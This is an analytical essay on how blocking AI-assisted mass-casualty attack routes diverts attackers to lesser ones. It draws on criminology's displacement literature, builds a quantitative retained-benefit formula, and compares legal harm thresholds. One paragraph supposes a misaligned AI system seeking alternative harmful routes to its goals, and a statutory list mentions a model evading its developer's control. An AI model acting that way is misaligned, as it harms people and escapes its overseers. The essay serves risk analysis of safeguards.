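# Diverting AI-enabled harm from mass-casualty routes to less severe ones: how much risk it removes and how to count it

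## What it means to divert harm from a worse route to a lesser one

Displacement occurs when someone who is blocked from causing harm in one way turns to another. Criminologists have argued about it since the 1970s, mostly over burglary, robbery and car theft. The argument now extends to artificial intelligence because AI developers build safeguards that withhold help with weapons capable of killing thousands, and people stopped by a safeguard can still look for other means.

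Suppose a man wants to kill as many people as he can, and he asks an AI model to help him make a biological weapon. When the model refuses, he gives up that plan and starts preparing a conventional attack instead, with a gun or a vehicle. His intentions have not changed, and people may still die. Whether the refusal reduces expected deaths depends on how likely each plan was to work and how many people each would have killed.

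A route is a way of causing harm, such as a biological attack, a cyberattack or a conventional attack. A mass-casualty route is one that could kill thousands of people or more if it succeeded. Severity is the harm that a successful attempt does, and the expected harm of an attempt is its probability of success multiplied by its severity. Suppose an AI model refuses to help a man with a biological attack, and he plans a conventional one instead. If, to use invented numbers, the biological plan had a 1 in 100 chance of killing 10,000 people and the conventional plan has a 1 in 2 chance of killing 20, the expected harm falls from 100 deaths to 10, even though he has not given up. But if the biological plan had only a 1 in 2,000 chance, its expected harm was 5 deaths, and the refusal has doubled the expected harm. Whether diversion reduces expected harm therefore depends on each route's probability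 of success as well as its severity.

The example also assumes, optimistically, that the refusal closed the biological route completely. A refusal removes only the uplift, which is how much AI assistance increases an actor's chance of success or the scale of harm. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) measures uplift against what a determined user could already get from open documents, search engines and ordinary software. If the man could have got just as far with a search engine, the refusal blocked nothing. If he continues without AI and is less likely to succeed, the refusal has reduced the risk even though he has not switched routes.

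The amount of uplift an AI system can withhold depends on who is asking. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), lone actors mainly gain information and troubleshooting and remain limited by their expertise and by the physical work, whereas organised groups can pool skills and turn the same information into something usable. Gaining knowledge is also different from gaining practical ability, and *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reserves the term "real uplift" for cases where an AI system brings a novice to practical competence at a complex technical task.

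Total expected harm depends on the number of attempts as well as the harm expected from each. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) splits risk into the number of actors, the number of attempts, the probability of success and the damage per attack. Switching routes can change any of these. For example, someone who had planned one enormous attack may carry out several small ones instead, and comparing a single attempt on each route would miss that.

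### Two opposite errors

It is easy to make the mistake of counting a blocked route as pure gain, as if nobody switched, because substitute attempts are hard to see. Andresen (2010), in *Displacement*, illustrates this with nine neighbourhoods laid out in a square. The middle one averages ten crimes in some period and the others average five each. A prevention scheme halves crime in the middle, and the five missing crimes reappear in five of the surrounding neighbourhoods, one in each. Although all five crimes have moved, a rise from five to six is well within ordinary variation, so an evaluator who looks for a statistically significant increase will probably find none. Andresen infers that measurements of displacement are probably too low.

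The difficulty is worse with mass violence. A refused attacker might act years later, by other means and in another country, and the attack might never be connected with the refusal. Developers' safeguard tests will not reveal the change of route either if they cover only the original one. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), a worked example of how a developer might argue that its safeguards are adequate, concedes that when there are many routes to harm, it is difficult to write a set of test requests that represents them all.

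The opposite mistake is to call the block worthless because "they will just do something else". Police often hear this argument. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 12*, part of a guide for crime analysts, reports the objection that window locks and surveillance cameras only move crime around.

That objection runs two claims together. One is that every blocked attempt gives way to another attempt, which is total displacement. The other is that the substitute attempts cause as much expected harm as the block avoided, which is full offset. Neither implies the other. In the first version of the example above, displacement was total and nine tenths of the expected harm disappeared. It can go the other way too: if half of the blocked attackers give up, and each of the rest makes ten attempts that are a fifth as harmful as the original, all of the harm is back. (In general the retained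 benefit, the fraction of the avoided harm that is left after subtracting the substitutes, is 1 − d·m·r, where d is the share of blocked attempts whose actors switch, m the average number of new attempts for each of those, and r the expected harm of one new attempt relative to one old one.)

A set of real figures shows how a count of incidents can hide the difference. From January 1971 all new cars in England had to have steering column locks. The textbook chapter *Situational measures and mechanisms* reproduces a comparison of car thefts in London before and after:

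| Cars taken | 1969 | 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| New cars | 192 | 47 |
| Old cars | 725 | 871 |
| All cars | 917 | 918 |

Thieves took 145 fewer new cars and 146 more old ones. On a count of thefts the locks look useless. On a count of losses the answer depends on what an old car was worth beside a new one, and it might well come out differently. (Two years of data cannot settle even the first point, since nobody knows how many cars thieves would have taken in 1973 without the locks.)

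### The hydraulic view

The claim that blocking is worthless usually rests on what criminologists call the hydraulic view of offenders, in which the urge or need to offend behaves like water under pressure, so stopping one outlet sends the flow to another. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing identifies two grounds for this view. One is that a propensity to offend builds up until the offender has to discharge it, and the other is that professional criminals and drug addicts need a certain income and will get it somehow.

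Andresen, following the criminologist Steven Lab, sets out the assumptions in more detail. The first is that offenders need to commit a fixed number of crimes, much as a diabetic needs a fixed quantity of insulin whatever the price. The others are that offenders are willing to change place, time, method and target, that they act rationally, and that alternatives are available to them. The assumption that offenders act rationally undermines the hydraulic view because it conflicts with the assumption of a fixed need. If offenders switch because the block has raised the risks or lowered the rewards, then high enough risks and low enough rewards should make some of them stop.

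The view gained support from a criminology that looked for the causes of crime in the offender's character and upbringing. Ronald Clarke, who worked on the opposing approach at Britain's Home Office from the early 1970s, recalls why it mattered whether opportunity is a cause of crime. If it is, removing opportunities should reduce crime, but if opportunity only determines when and where a crime happens, removing it should only move the crime. Clarke's approach, which became known as situational crime prevention, changes the immediate circumstances of a crime, such as locks, lighting and supervision, without trying to change the offender's character.

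The hydraulic view is an odd argument against prevention, though. Clarke and Weisburd, in *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits*, describe this older theory as holding that a change of circumstances could affect the pattern of crime but not its volume. The argument for diversion needs only a change of pattern, because even if a fixed number of people are going to attack someone, it matters a great deal what they attack with.

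### Benign and malign displacement

In their 1990 essay on crime placement, displacement and deflection, Robert Barr and Ken Pease questioned whether displacement was always bad. Most defenders of situational prevention had answered the hydraulic view, that blocked crime simply moves elsewhere, by denying that displacement was inevitable, and studies have mostly found it to be partial. Barr and Pease called displacement benign when it leaves a more desirable pattern of crime than before and malign when it leaves a worse one. As Andresen summarises the argument, even perfect displacement may benefit society, because people have preferences among crimes. A simple assault, for example, does far less harm to the victim and everyone else than a sexual assault. Displacement can also be malign, as when car thieves take up armed robbery.

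Barr and Pease treated deflection, the steering of crime away from a target, as something authorities could do deliberately. They argued that the distribution of crime already results from decisions by the public, politicians and police, some of them unconscious, and that different decisions could produce a less harmful distribution. Insurance companies were already deflecting crime for commercial reasons.

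In criminology, "benign" displacement covers more than a fall in total harm. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Defining Displacement* lists less serious crimes and fewer crimes, but also the same crimes spread over more victims, or moved away from children and the elderly. The last two are judgements about fairness, and they can conflict with reducing total harm. The narrower sense is the useful one for mass-casualty routes, so here displacement is benign if it leaves less harm than there was before the intervention, and malign if it leaves more. Fairness still matters, because the people the man in the example now endangers are probably not those his first plan endangered, and a policy of deliberate deflection has to be justified to them.

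For years few people pursued the idea. Clarke and Weisburd admit that defenders of situational prevention, busy arguing that displacement was rare, overlooked the possibility that it might be benign. The two were more concerned with another neglected effect, which they named diffusion of benefits. A preventive measure sometimes reduces crimes it does not directly address, because offenders overestimate its reach or decide that crime is no longer worth the effort.

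### Barnes on making use of displacement

Barnes (1995), in *Defining and Optimizing Displacement*, developed Barr and Pease's argument furthest. He found almost nobody who held the pessimistic position. Its fullest statements came from supporters of situational prevention, who set it out in order to refute it. Barnes thought they had also chosen the wrong half to refute, the claim that displacement happens. In his view, nobody can prove that it did not happen, partly because researchers cannot agree on what would count as displacement.

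He lays out four ranges of disagreement:

- whether one has to know the individual offender's reasons, or can go by a rise in some other crime across a whole area;
- whether the new crime has to be the work of the person who was blocked, or may be the work of others who heard about the block;
- whether it has to replace that particular failed attempt, or whether any later crime will do;
- how long one goes on looking.

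Definitions of displacement also differ in how much time can pass between the blocked crime and the one that replaces it. One study of burglars counted only offences on the same day. Barnes, by contrast, imagines "generational" displacement, in which young criminals rob convenience stores because security technology wiped out bank burglary years before and nobody is left to teach it to them. Depending on the definition, displacement is impossible, inevitable or anything in between. The same problem arises with an attacker whom an AI refuses to help. If he shoots strangers three years later over a new grievance, it is not obvious whether that attack counts as an effect of the refusal.

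Barnes argues that prevention can succeed "even when displacement is both inevitable and complete". Airport metal detectors may have pushed terrorists into other activities, but millions of air passengers are better off. The replacement crimes may also be less serious. Barnes borrows the idea of familiarity decay from the criminologist John Eck, which holds that the less familiar an alternative is, the less likely the offender is to take it up. Someone who moves from forging cheques to credit-card fraud faces a higher chance of failure or arrest in the first few attempts. If that method is blocked too, the next will be even less familiar, and Barnes thinks a succession of such moves could end with the offender giving up crime altogether.

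Barnes therefore recommends making the switch as disruptive as possible. A measure that forces only a small adjustment, such as a different street or hour, lets offenders learn at their own pace and may even expand their repertoire. Forcing them into a different type of crime is the most disruptive. Barnes leaves open whether authorities should impose many obstacles at once or add them one at a time.

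Barnes does not test his argument in the chapter. He gives no examples of successive displacements driving offenders to stop, and he acknowledges that research on how displacement happens was lacking. His point about severity applies fairly well to mass-casualty weapons. Familiarity decay applies less well, because a burglar's preferred method is the one he knows, whereas a lone attacker who asks an AI model for help with a biological weapon has probably never made one. When he turns to a gun or a vehicle, he may be moving to something easier and more likely to work. Diversion then reduces expected harm only if the lower severity of the new route outweighs its higher chance of success.

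### Human attackers and misaligned systems

Criminology deals only with people, but in AI safety the blocked actor may also be a misaligned system, meaning an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) separates misuse from misalignment by which actor has the bad intent, because measures against bad human actors differ significantly from measures against bad AI actors. A human attacker has limited time, skill and nerve, so a block may lead him to settle for less harm or give up. A misaligned system might search for alternatives quickly and with little effort, and if harming people is only a means to its goal, it will switch to a less harmful route only if that route also serves the goal.

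## How to calculate the net effect of blocking a route

An analyst comparing two routes needs a common unit, and the natural one is the expected harm of a single attempt. Risk modellers already use something close to it when they multiply the chance of success by the damage. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out the general method that *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies to cyberattacks, with a separate model for each scenario. Separate models are convenient, but they make substitution easy to miss. If an analyst adds a safeguard to a model of biological attacks, the estimated risk falls there, but the estimate in a model of conventional attacks won't rise unless the analyst adds the displaced attempts to it.

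### Deriving the retained benefit

Suppose a safeguard stops N attempts on some route. Each had a probability p₁ of succeeding and would have killed s₁ people on average if it did, so its expected harm was h₁ = p₁ × s₁. (Deaths are only one possible measure of harm, and other measures can give a different answer.) The harm avoided is

N × h₁.

Some of the people behind these attempts give up. Others, who account for a share d of the N attempts, try another route and make m new attempts on average for each one they lost. That makes N × d × m new attempts. If each has expected harm h₂ = p₂ × s₂, the harm added is

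N × d × m × h₂.

The net benefit is the first quantity minus the second. Dividing it by the harm avoided, N × h₁, and writing r for h₂ / h₁, gives the retained benefit:

1 − d·m·r.

N cancels out, so the fraction is the same whether the safeguard stops one attempt or a thousand. A value of 1 means substitutes caused no harm, 0 means they caused as much harm as the safeguard prevented, and a negative value means they caused more, which is called malign displacement. The value can fall far below 0 because there is no limit to how much worse the substitute can be.

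In the simplest case, from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's advice to police, crimes fall by 100 where the police acted and rise by 50 in a comparison area, for a net reduction of 50. This is the same formula with r = 1 and d·m = 0.5. The rise could come from fifty offenders who each commit one new crime or from ten who each commit five. After the fact, the difference hardly matters, because the formula uses only the product of d and m. But a forecaster has to guess d and m separately, and m is probably harder to guess. When nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates for *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, they disagreed far more about AI's effect on quantities, such as the number of attackers and attempts, than about its effect on probabilities.

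The averages also have to cover the right people. The value of h₂ is the mean over the attempts people go on to make, and those who switch may be more capable than those who give up.

### Ten blocked attempts

The numbers in this example are invented. Ten attackers each plan one attempt on a mass-casualty route, which has a 1% chance of success and would kill 100,000 people if it succeeded. The substitute has a 40% chance of success and would kill 20. We assume that all ten attackers switch, which is a sensible worst case given Barnes's point that nobody can rule out total displacement.

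| Invented figures | Blocked route | One substitute attempt each | Five substitute attempts each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| Chance of success | 1% | 40% | 40% |
| Deaths per success | 100,000 | 20 | 20 |
| Expected deaths per attempt | 1,000 | 8 | 8 |
| Total expected deaths | 10,000 | 80 | 400 |
| Retained benefit | – | 99.2% | 96% |

The harm ratio r is 8 / 1,000, or 0.008, so each attacker would have to make 125 substitute attempts, about 50 of them successful, to fully offset the benefit of blocking the route.

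An observer would usually see more deaths with the safeguard than without it. Without it, there is a 90% chance that all ten attempts fail and nobody dies. With it, about four of the ten substitute attacks succeed, about 80 people die, and at least one attack almost certainly succeeds. The argument for the safeguard therefore depends entirely on the remaining 10% of cases, in which at least 100,000 people would have died without it.

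### Several substitutes, and blocks that leak

Attackers won't all choose the same alternative. With several substitute routes, each has its own share, number of attempts and harm ratio, and the retained benefit becomes

1 − (d₁·m₁·r₁ + d₂·m₂·r₂ + …).

An attacker who tries two routes counts towards both, so the shares can add up to more than 1.

An estimate that considers only the most likely substitute can be badly wrong. Suppose that five of the ten attackers turn to the route with 8 expected deaths per attempt, three find one with 100, and two give up. The first group adds 40 expected deaths and the second adds 300. The retained benefit is still 96.6%, but the less popular substitute accounts for nearly nine tenths of the remaining harm. If one of the ten found a second mass-casualty route as dangerous as the first, it would add 1,000 expected deaths and lower the retained benefit by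 ten percentage points.

Most blocks also let some attempts through. If a safeguard stops a fraction b of all attempts, the rest carry on as before, and total expected harm on all routes falls by

b × (1 − d·m·r).

If b is 0.6, four of ten attempts go ahead and account for 4,000 expected deaths, while the six displaced attempts account for 48. Total harm falls by 59.5%. The safeguard's developer would therefore gain far more by stopping one more attempt than by finding out where the six displaced attempts went.

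The calculation works the same way for attackers who continue on the blocked route without an AI model's help. If a fraction f of the attackers persist, with a fraction k of their original expected harm, the term to subtract is f·k. Suppose three of the ten persist with a tenth of their original chance of success, and the other seven switch to the conventional attack. The three who persist account for 300 expected deaths and the seven who switch account for 56, so the retained benefit is 96.4%.

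### The break-even probability

The safeguard can do net harm if the blocked route would almost never have worked. If the route's chance of success is 0.0005% (1 in 200,000) instead of 1%, and the other numbers stay the same, each attempt causes 0.5 expected deaths and the ten together cause 5. Diversion still causes 80. The harm ratio is 16 and the retained benefit is −15, so the safeguard adds 75 expected deaths.

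The break-even point is where the substitutes cause exactly as much expected harm as the block avoided, d·m·h₂ = h₁. Writing out h₁ and h₂ and solving for p₁ shows that diversion reduces harm only if

p₁ > d·m·p₂·s₂ / s₁.

If every blocked attacker makes one substitute attempt, the threshold is 0.4 × 20 / 100,000 = 0.008%, or 1 in 12,500. It rises to 0.04% if each makes five attempts, and falls to 0.004% if half give up and the rest try once.

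Whether diversion works or fails in the example, a successful attack by the blocked route kills 5,000 times as many people as a successful substitute. Lower severity per successful attack is therefore not enough to ensure that blocking the route reduces harm. If every attacker switches and makes one new attempt, expected harm per *attempt* has to be lower, which here means that the substitute must be less than 5,000 times as likely to succeed. If each attacker makes several new attempts, harm per attempt has to be lower by a factor greater than the number of new attempts. If most attackers give up, harm per attempt can even be somewhat higher than on the blocked route.

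It can be hard to tell which side of the threshold a real route is on. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, expects terrorists to continue to find it "exceedingly difficult" to obtain and use nuclear weapons. That description fits a 1 in 1,000 chance of success as well as a 1 in 1,000,000 chance, so it is too imprecise to show whether diversion from such a plot would help. Murray and colleagues similarly criticize qualitative risk assessment because forecasts using words like "significantly" are much harder to prove wrong.

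Uncertainty about p₁ tends to favour the block. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 99% chance that the probability of success is 0.0005% and a 1% chance that it is 1%. The expected harm of an attempt is then 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 1,000, or about 10.5 deaths, which is more than the 8 expected from the substitute. The block is therefore worthwhile even though it very probably does more harm than good.

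To allow for the chance that the route is hopeless, the analyst has to average the harms first and divide afterwards. Expected deaths across the ten attempts fall from about 105 to 80, so the retained benefit is about 0.24. Taking a weighted average of the retained benefits instead (−15 if the route is hopeless and 0.992 if it isn't) gives about −14.8, which wrongly suggests that blocking the route greatly increases deaths. This mistake would be easy to make in practice. Murray and colleagues put a range on every parameter and simulate thousands of draws from those ranges, and someone who extended their method to displacement might well compute a retained benefit for each draw and average the results.

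### Whether failed plots waste attackers' effort

If mass-casualty plots nearly always fail, blocking them may do more harm than good, because they use up years and money that attackers might otherwise spend on something that works. RANE's *Bioterrorism Sudden Death Overtime* (2007), an article from a private intelligence firm, compares the cult Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 nerve-agent attack on the Tokyo subway, which killed 12 people after a weapons programme costing millions of dollars, with the 2004 Madrid train bombings, which killed 191 and cost a few thousand. These two cases are hand-picked, and the comparison sets the cost of a whole programme against that of a single attack. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, after the cult's biological weapons failed, its leader decided that Americans were exaggerating bioterrorism to lure groups like his into a dead end.

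In terms of the formula, this is mostly a claim about m. If money is what limits attackers, and a plot on the blocked route costs c₁ while a substitute costs c₂, the block frees enough for c₁ / c₂ substitute attempts. With d equal to 1, diversion then helps only if

h₂ / c₂ < h₁ / c₁,

so the comparison is of harm per dollar, which is much less favourable to diversion than harm per attempt. Let the blocked plot cost $5 million and the substitute $5,000, again as invented numbers. Then m is 1,000, and the ten displaced attackers cause 80,000 expected deaths where the block avoided 10,000. The objection would defeat even the version of the example in which the blocked route has a 1% chance of success.

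Money is probably not the limit, though, because each of the ten would have to carry out 1,000 attacks, and attackers tend to die in their attacks or end up in prison. If each attempt has a probability q of ending in the attacker's death or capture, he can make at most 1 / q attempts on average. If q is 0.1, that means at most ten attempts each and 800 expected deaths for the whole group, so blocking the route retains at least 92% of its benefit. Attackers could average the 125 attempts each needed for full offset only if the chance of death or capture were no more than 0.8% per attempt.

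The objection also assumes that attackers don't switch routes after a plot fails. Some do so without being blocked, as Aum did when it turned from biological to chemical weapons. Their later attacks should be counted in the expected deaths without the safeguard. In the low-probability version of the example, if every plotter who failed would have moved on to the same substitute anyway, an attempt on the first route leads to 0.5 expected deaths directly and about 8 from the substitute attacks that follow. The total is about 8.5, compared with 8 with the safeguard. In that case, the safeguard makes the substitute attacks happen sooner but doesn't add any. A weaker version of the objection still holds, because the later attacks without the safeguard give the police longer to find the plotters.

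Attackers can also learn from failure. Bleek warns that failed attacks may be early signs of more successful ones, and thinks that Aum's own bungling caused its troubles as much as the difficulty of the task did. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary whose team interviewed members of the cult, compared the threat from such groups to Russian roulette. Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes him as saying that cults pursue bizarre and sterile ideas until "one of those chambers turns out to be loaded". By the earlier calculation, blocking all attempts reduces expected deaths even if only about one in a hundred comes from a group with a 1% chance of success and the rest are hopeless.

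The objection is strongest when a route is nearly hopeless for everyone and the people pursuing it would stay on it indefinitely without learning anything. That case deserves consideration, but a developer would find it hard to recognise in advance.

### Means, medians and heavy tails

The severities s₁ and s₂ are means. Using medians or other typical values instead would give the wrong answer, because expected total harm is the number of attempts multiplied by the mean harm per attempt. Means and medians are close for something like human height, but they can be far apart for deaths from mass violence and disease, which are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few enormous events account for much of the total.

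Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, illustrate how far the median can fall below the mean, using a lognormal distribution, a skewed curve with a thinner tail than that of pandemics. In their example, 85% of outcomes are below the mean, and half are below 13% of it. Suppose deaths from successful attacks on one route follow that curve with a median of 1,000, while successful attacks on another always kill 2,000 people. The second route has twice the median, but the first has a mean of about 7,700, so over many successes on each, the first would kill nearly four times as many people.

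Medians are even more misleading when failed attempts are counted, because any attempt with less than a 50% chance of success has a median harm of zero. In the ten-attempt example, the median outcome is no deaths without the safeguard and 80 deaths with it, so someone comparing medians would reject the safeguard even though it reduces expected deaths by 9,920.

However, the mean may be impossible to measure. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020) uses data from the past 2,500 years and finds that pandemic deaths are extremely fat-tailed, a pattern shared by very few other things, including war casualties. Taleb and colleagues report a tail so heavy that the fitted curve has no finite mean. The real mean is finite, since deaths can't exceed the number of people alive, but an average of past pandemics is a very poor guide to it. For one common heavy-tailed distribution, they calculate that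 a sample average would need 10¹⁴ observations to be as reliable as an average of 30 observations from a normal distribution. They conclude that forecasters should study the tail instead of predicting the mean, and that naive cost-benefit analysis can fail in such cases.

That warning applies to r for any route that involves contagion, but an analyst can argue for diversion with only a lower bound on h₁, the harm from the blocked route. One way to get this bound is to count every outcome above 100,000 deaths as exactly 100,000, which makes h₁ too low and r too high. If diversion still reduces expected harm under this cap, the reduction would be larger with the full death tolls counted. The cap is safe only for the blocked route, because capping the harm of the substitute would make the safeguard look better than it is.

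Casualties from conventional weapons are heavy-tailed too. In *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007) analysed 10,878 attacks since 1968 that killed or injured at least one person. The mean number of casualties was 274 for chemical and biological weapons, 18.9 for explosives, 4.1 for firearms and 2.4 for knives. But the chemical and biological mean is based on 19 attacks, and one of them, on the Tokyo subway, accounts for 5,012 of the roughly 5,200 casualties. Clauset and colleagues describe the recorded severity of that attack as erroneously high. Excluding the attack lowers the mean to about 11, which makes chemical and biological attacks look a little over half as harmful as bombings instead of fourteen times as harmful.

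These averages also cannot be used as h₁ and h₂. The analysis left out more than 17,000 recorded events in which nobody was hurt, so its figures measure severity only among events that hurt someone. They also count injuries and deaths together.

*Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (2012) gives an idea of how much of the risk of catastrophic attacks comes from ordinary weapons. It estimates the historical probability of such an attack at 0.374 for explosives (90% confidence interval 0.167 to 0.766) and 0.118 for firearms (0.015 to 0.320). These intervals are very wide, and the paper urges strong caution about reading such figures as forecasts.

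The average of 20 deaths per successful substitute in the ten-attempt example therefore has to include rare, very large attacks. If one success in a hundred killed 3,000 people and the rest killed 20, the mean would be about 50. The retained benefit would still be 98%, because the blocked route was so much worse, but the break-even probability would rise from 0.008% to 0.02%. For a route with little chance of success, that rise could turn blocking from a net benefit into a net harm.

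### When a block discourages other routes

Attempts on other routes sometimes fall after a block. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* describes displacement as the exception in police work and says that its opposite, diffusion of benefits, is at least as likely. The formula can represent such a fall with a negative displaced share, d. Since a fraction of attempts can't be negative, N·d·m must then be read as the net change in attempts on the other route. If attempts there fall, d·m is negative and the retained benefit exceeds 1.

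The added benefit from deterring attempts on other routes depends on r. Suppose that blocking ten biological attempts also deters five conventional ones, perhaps because would-be attackers think the authorities are now watching for both. Then d·m is −0.5. With r at 0.008, the retained benefit rises only to 100.4%, which is 40 fewer expected deaths on top of 10,000. If the five abandoned attempts had been on a second mass-casualty route as dangerous as the first, r would be 1 and the retained benefit 150%. Diffusion can matter a lot in policing because nearby crimes are usually about as serious as the ones targeted. For a safeguard against mass-casualty weapons, the diffusion worth looking for is to other mass-casualty routes.

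## How the choice of harm measure changes the result

Other ways to score a diversion seem as reasonable as expected deaths but give very different results. For example, the same ten attackers as before have a mass-casualty route with a 1% chance of killing 100,000 people. When a safeguard blocks it, each attacker makes one conventional attempt with a 40% chance of killing 20.

| Measure | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard | The diversion looks |
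|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 10 | 10 | useless |
| Expected successful attacks | 0.1 | 4 | harmful |
| Expected attacks that kill more than 50 | 0.1 | 0 | perfect |
| Expected deaths | 10,000 | 80 | nearly perfect (down 99.2%) |

The attacks are the same in every row, and only the weight given to each one differs. If w(s) is the weight of a successful attack that kills s people, the last three measures all have the form

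N × p × w(s),

where N is the number of attempts and p their chance of success. A count of successful attacks sets w(s) to 1 whatever the death toll. A count of deaths sets it to s. The threshold measure sets it to 1 if s is above 50 and to 0 otherwise. A count of attempts leaves out even the chance of success.

The argument that "they will just do something else" relies on counting attempts. Counting successful attacks is closer to what the public would notice, and it is the most politically awkward of the four measures because diversion makes successful attacks forty times as common. It works well enough when all attacks kill about the same number of people, but here one kind kills 5,000 times as many as the other.

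The count of successful attacks is still useful because it shows how many small attacks the safeguard adds for each large one it removes. The safeguard removes 0.1 large attacks and adds 4 small ones, a ratio of 40 to 1. Anyone who thinks that killing 100,000 people is more than 40 times as bad as killing 20 should accept that trade.

### Where laws and companies draw the line

Rules for AI developers mostly use thresholds. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with very large amounts of computing power. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The New York State Senate's text of the 2026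 amendment to the RAISE Act uses the same definition. The governor signed the amendment in March, and the law takes effect in January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

California and New York both started with a higher threshold. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier draft of SB 53 gives more than 100 people, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) lists 100 or more deaths for New York's act before it was amended. An attack that killed 75 people would have fallen below both earlier thresholds but is above the current ones.

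OpenAI uses two different harm thresholds. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to show how the company complies with California's law and the EU's code of practice, refers to more than 50 fatalities or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which governs the risks the company considers most serious, defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. An attack that killed 200 people would count under the first document but not the second. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI is revising the *Preparedness Framework*, so the higher threshold may change.

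Other definitions give no number. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI uses the AI Act's concept of systemic risk, which covers significant effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework refers to severe harm without specifying a death toll. By contrast, Anthropic's original 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of catastrophe.

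Researchers sometimes use a much higher threshold. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks on a five-level scale. The top level, "catastrophic", began at 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The second level ran up to a million deaths, and the third covered 1 to 99 casualties. A diversion that cut an attack's death toll from 900,000 to 200 would not show up on this scale, because both tolls fall in the second level.

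Each threshold also implies a rate of exchange between lives and money:

| Definition | Casualties | Money | Money per casualty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | more than 50 dead or seriously injured | more than $1 billion | about $20 million |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | thousands dead or gravely injured | hundreds of billions of dollars | roughly $100 million |
| Saeri and colleagues | more than 1 million dead | more than $100 billion | about $100,000 |

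The last column divides one figure by the other, and none of these documents proposes the resulting price. Saeri and colleagues warn that their anchors for different kinds of harm may not be equivalent. But the rate matters if a blocked attacker turns from killing people to a cyberattack that mainly costs money. On the experts' scale, switching from a million deaths to $100 billion in damage does not reduce the harm. At California's implied rate, $100 billion equals 5,000 casualties, so the same switch removes 99.5% of the harm.

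### What falls below the line

A measure that counts only harm above a threshold overstates the benefit of diversion when all the substitute attacks fall below that threshold. In the version of the example where the blocked route has a 0.0005% chance of success, the safeguard raises expected deaths from 5 to 80. The expected number of attacks that kill more than 50 people still falls to zero, so by that measure the safeguard is fully effective even though it adds 75 expected deaths.

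Requiring the harm to come from a single incident has a similar effect. Five attacks with 20 deaths each kill 100 people, but none of them exceeds the threshold. An attacker who replaces one large plot with a series of small attacks is therefore not counted, however many people he kills in total.

California and New York would exclude most displaced harm even if they lowered the number to one. Their definitions cover only incidents in which a frontier model does one of a few listed things:

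- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Suppose a model refuses to help a man with a biological weapon, and he instead drives a lorry into a crowd and kills 60 people without help from AI. The death toll is above 50, but no model did anything on the list. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a comparable filter. It tracks a capability only if the harm is "net new", meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools available in about 2021. Attacks with lorries and guns do not meet that condition.

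These definitions suit their purpose of settling what developers have to assess and guard against. It would be odd to hold a company responsible for every crime committed by someone its model had refused. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work deals with lesser harms. *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, likewise confines "misuse" to severe, large-scale scenarios. But a fall in catastrophic risk, defined this way, does not measure the total harm a safeguard prevents.

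### Why a few attacks account for most deaths

A line at 50 deaths would matter less if attacks clustered around a typical size, but they don't. Clauset and colleagues found that the frequency of terrorist attacks falls as a power of their severity, so that the probability of an attack with x casualties is proportional to

x^−α.

Clauset and a co-author later estimated α at about 2.4 for attacks that killed at least ten people. At that value, each doubling of the death toll, whether from 10 to 20 or from 1,000 to 2,000, reduces the number of attacks at least that large by a little over 60%.

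If the power law held exactly, half of the attacks in this group would kill fewer than 17 people, but the mean death toll would be 35. The deadliest 10% of attacks would account for just over half of all deaths, and the deadliest 1% for more than a quarter. Attacks that killed 50 or fewer would make up nine tenths of the group and cause nearly half of the deaths. A threshold of 50 leaves out all of these attacks and the deaths they cause.

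The real record is even more skewed by its largest event. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people, almost six times as many as the next-largest event in the data. The 2012 paper on large terrorist events estimated the chance of at least one attack that large between 1968 and 2007 at 11% to 35%, so the attacks were unusual but not far out of line with the other events.

An analyst who drops such events as outliers will underestimate the mean. With α at 2.4, leaving out attacks that kill more than 1,000 people removes about one attack in 630 but lowers mean deaths per attack from 35 to about 29. With α at 2.2, which would be hard to rule out with a small sample, the same cut lowers the mean from 60 to 36. The cut therefore makes two very different risks look similar. At an α of 2 or less, the theoretical mean is infinite, and any finite answer depends on where the analyst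 sets the cutoff.

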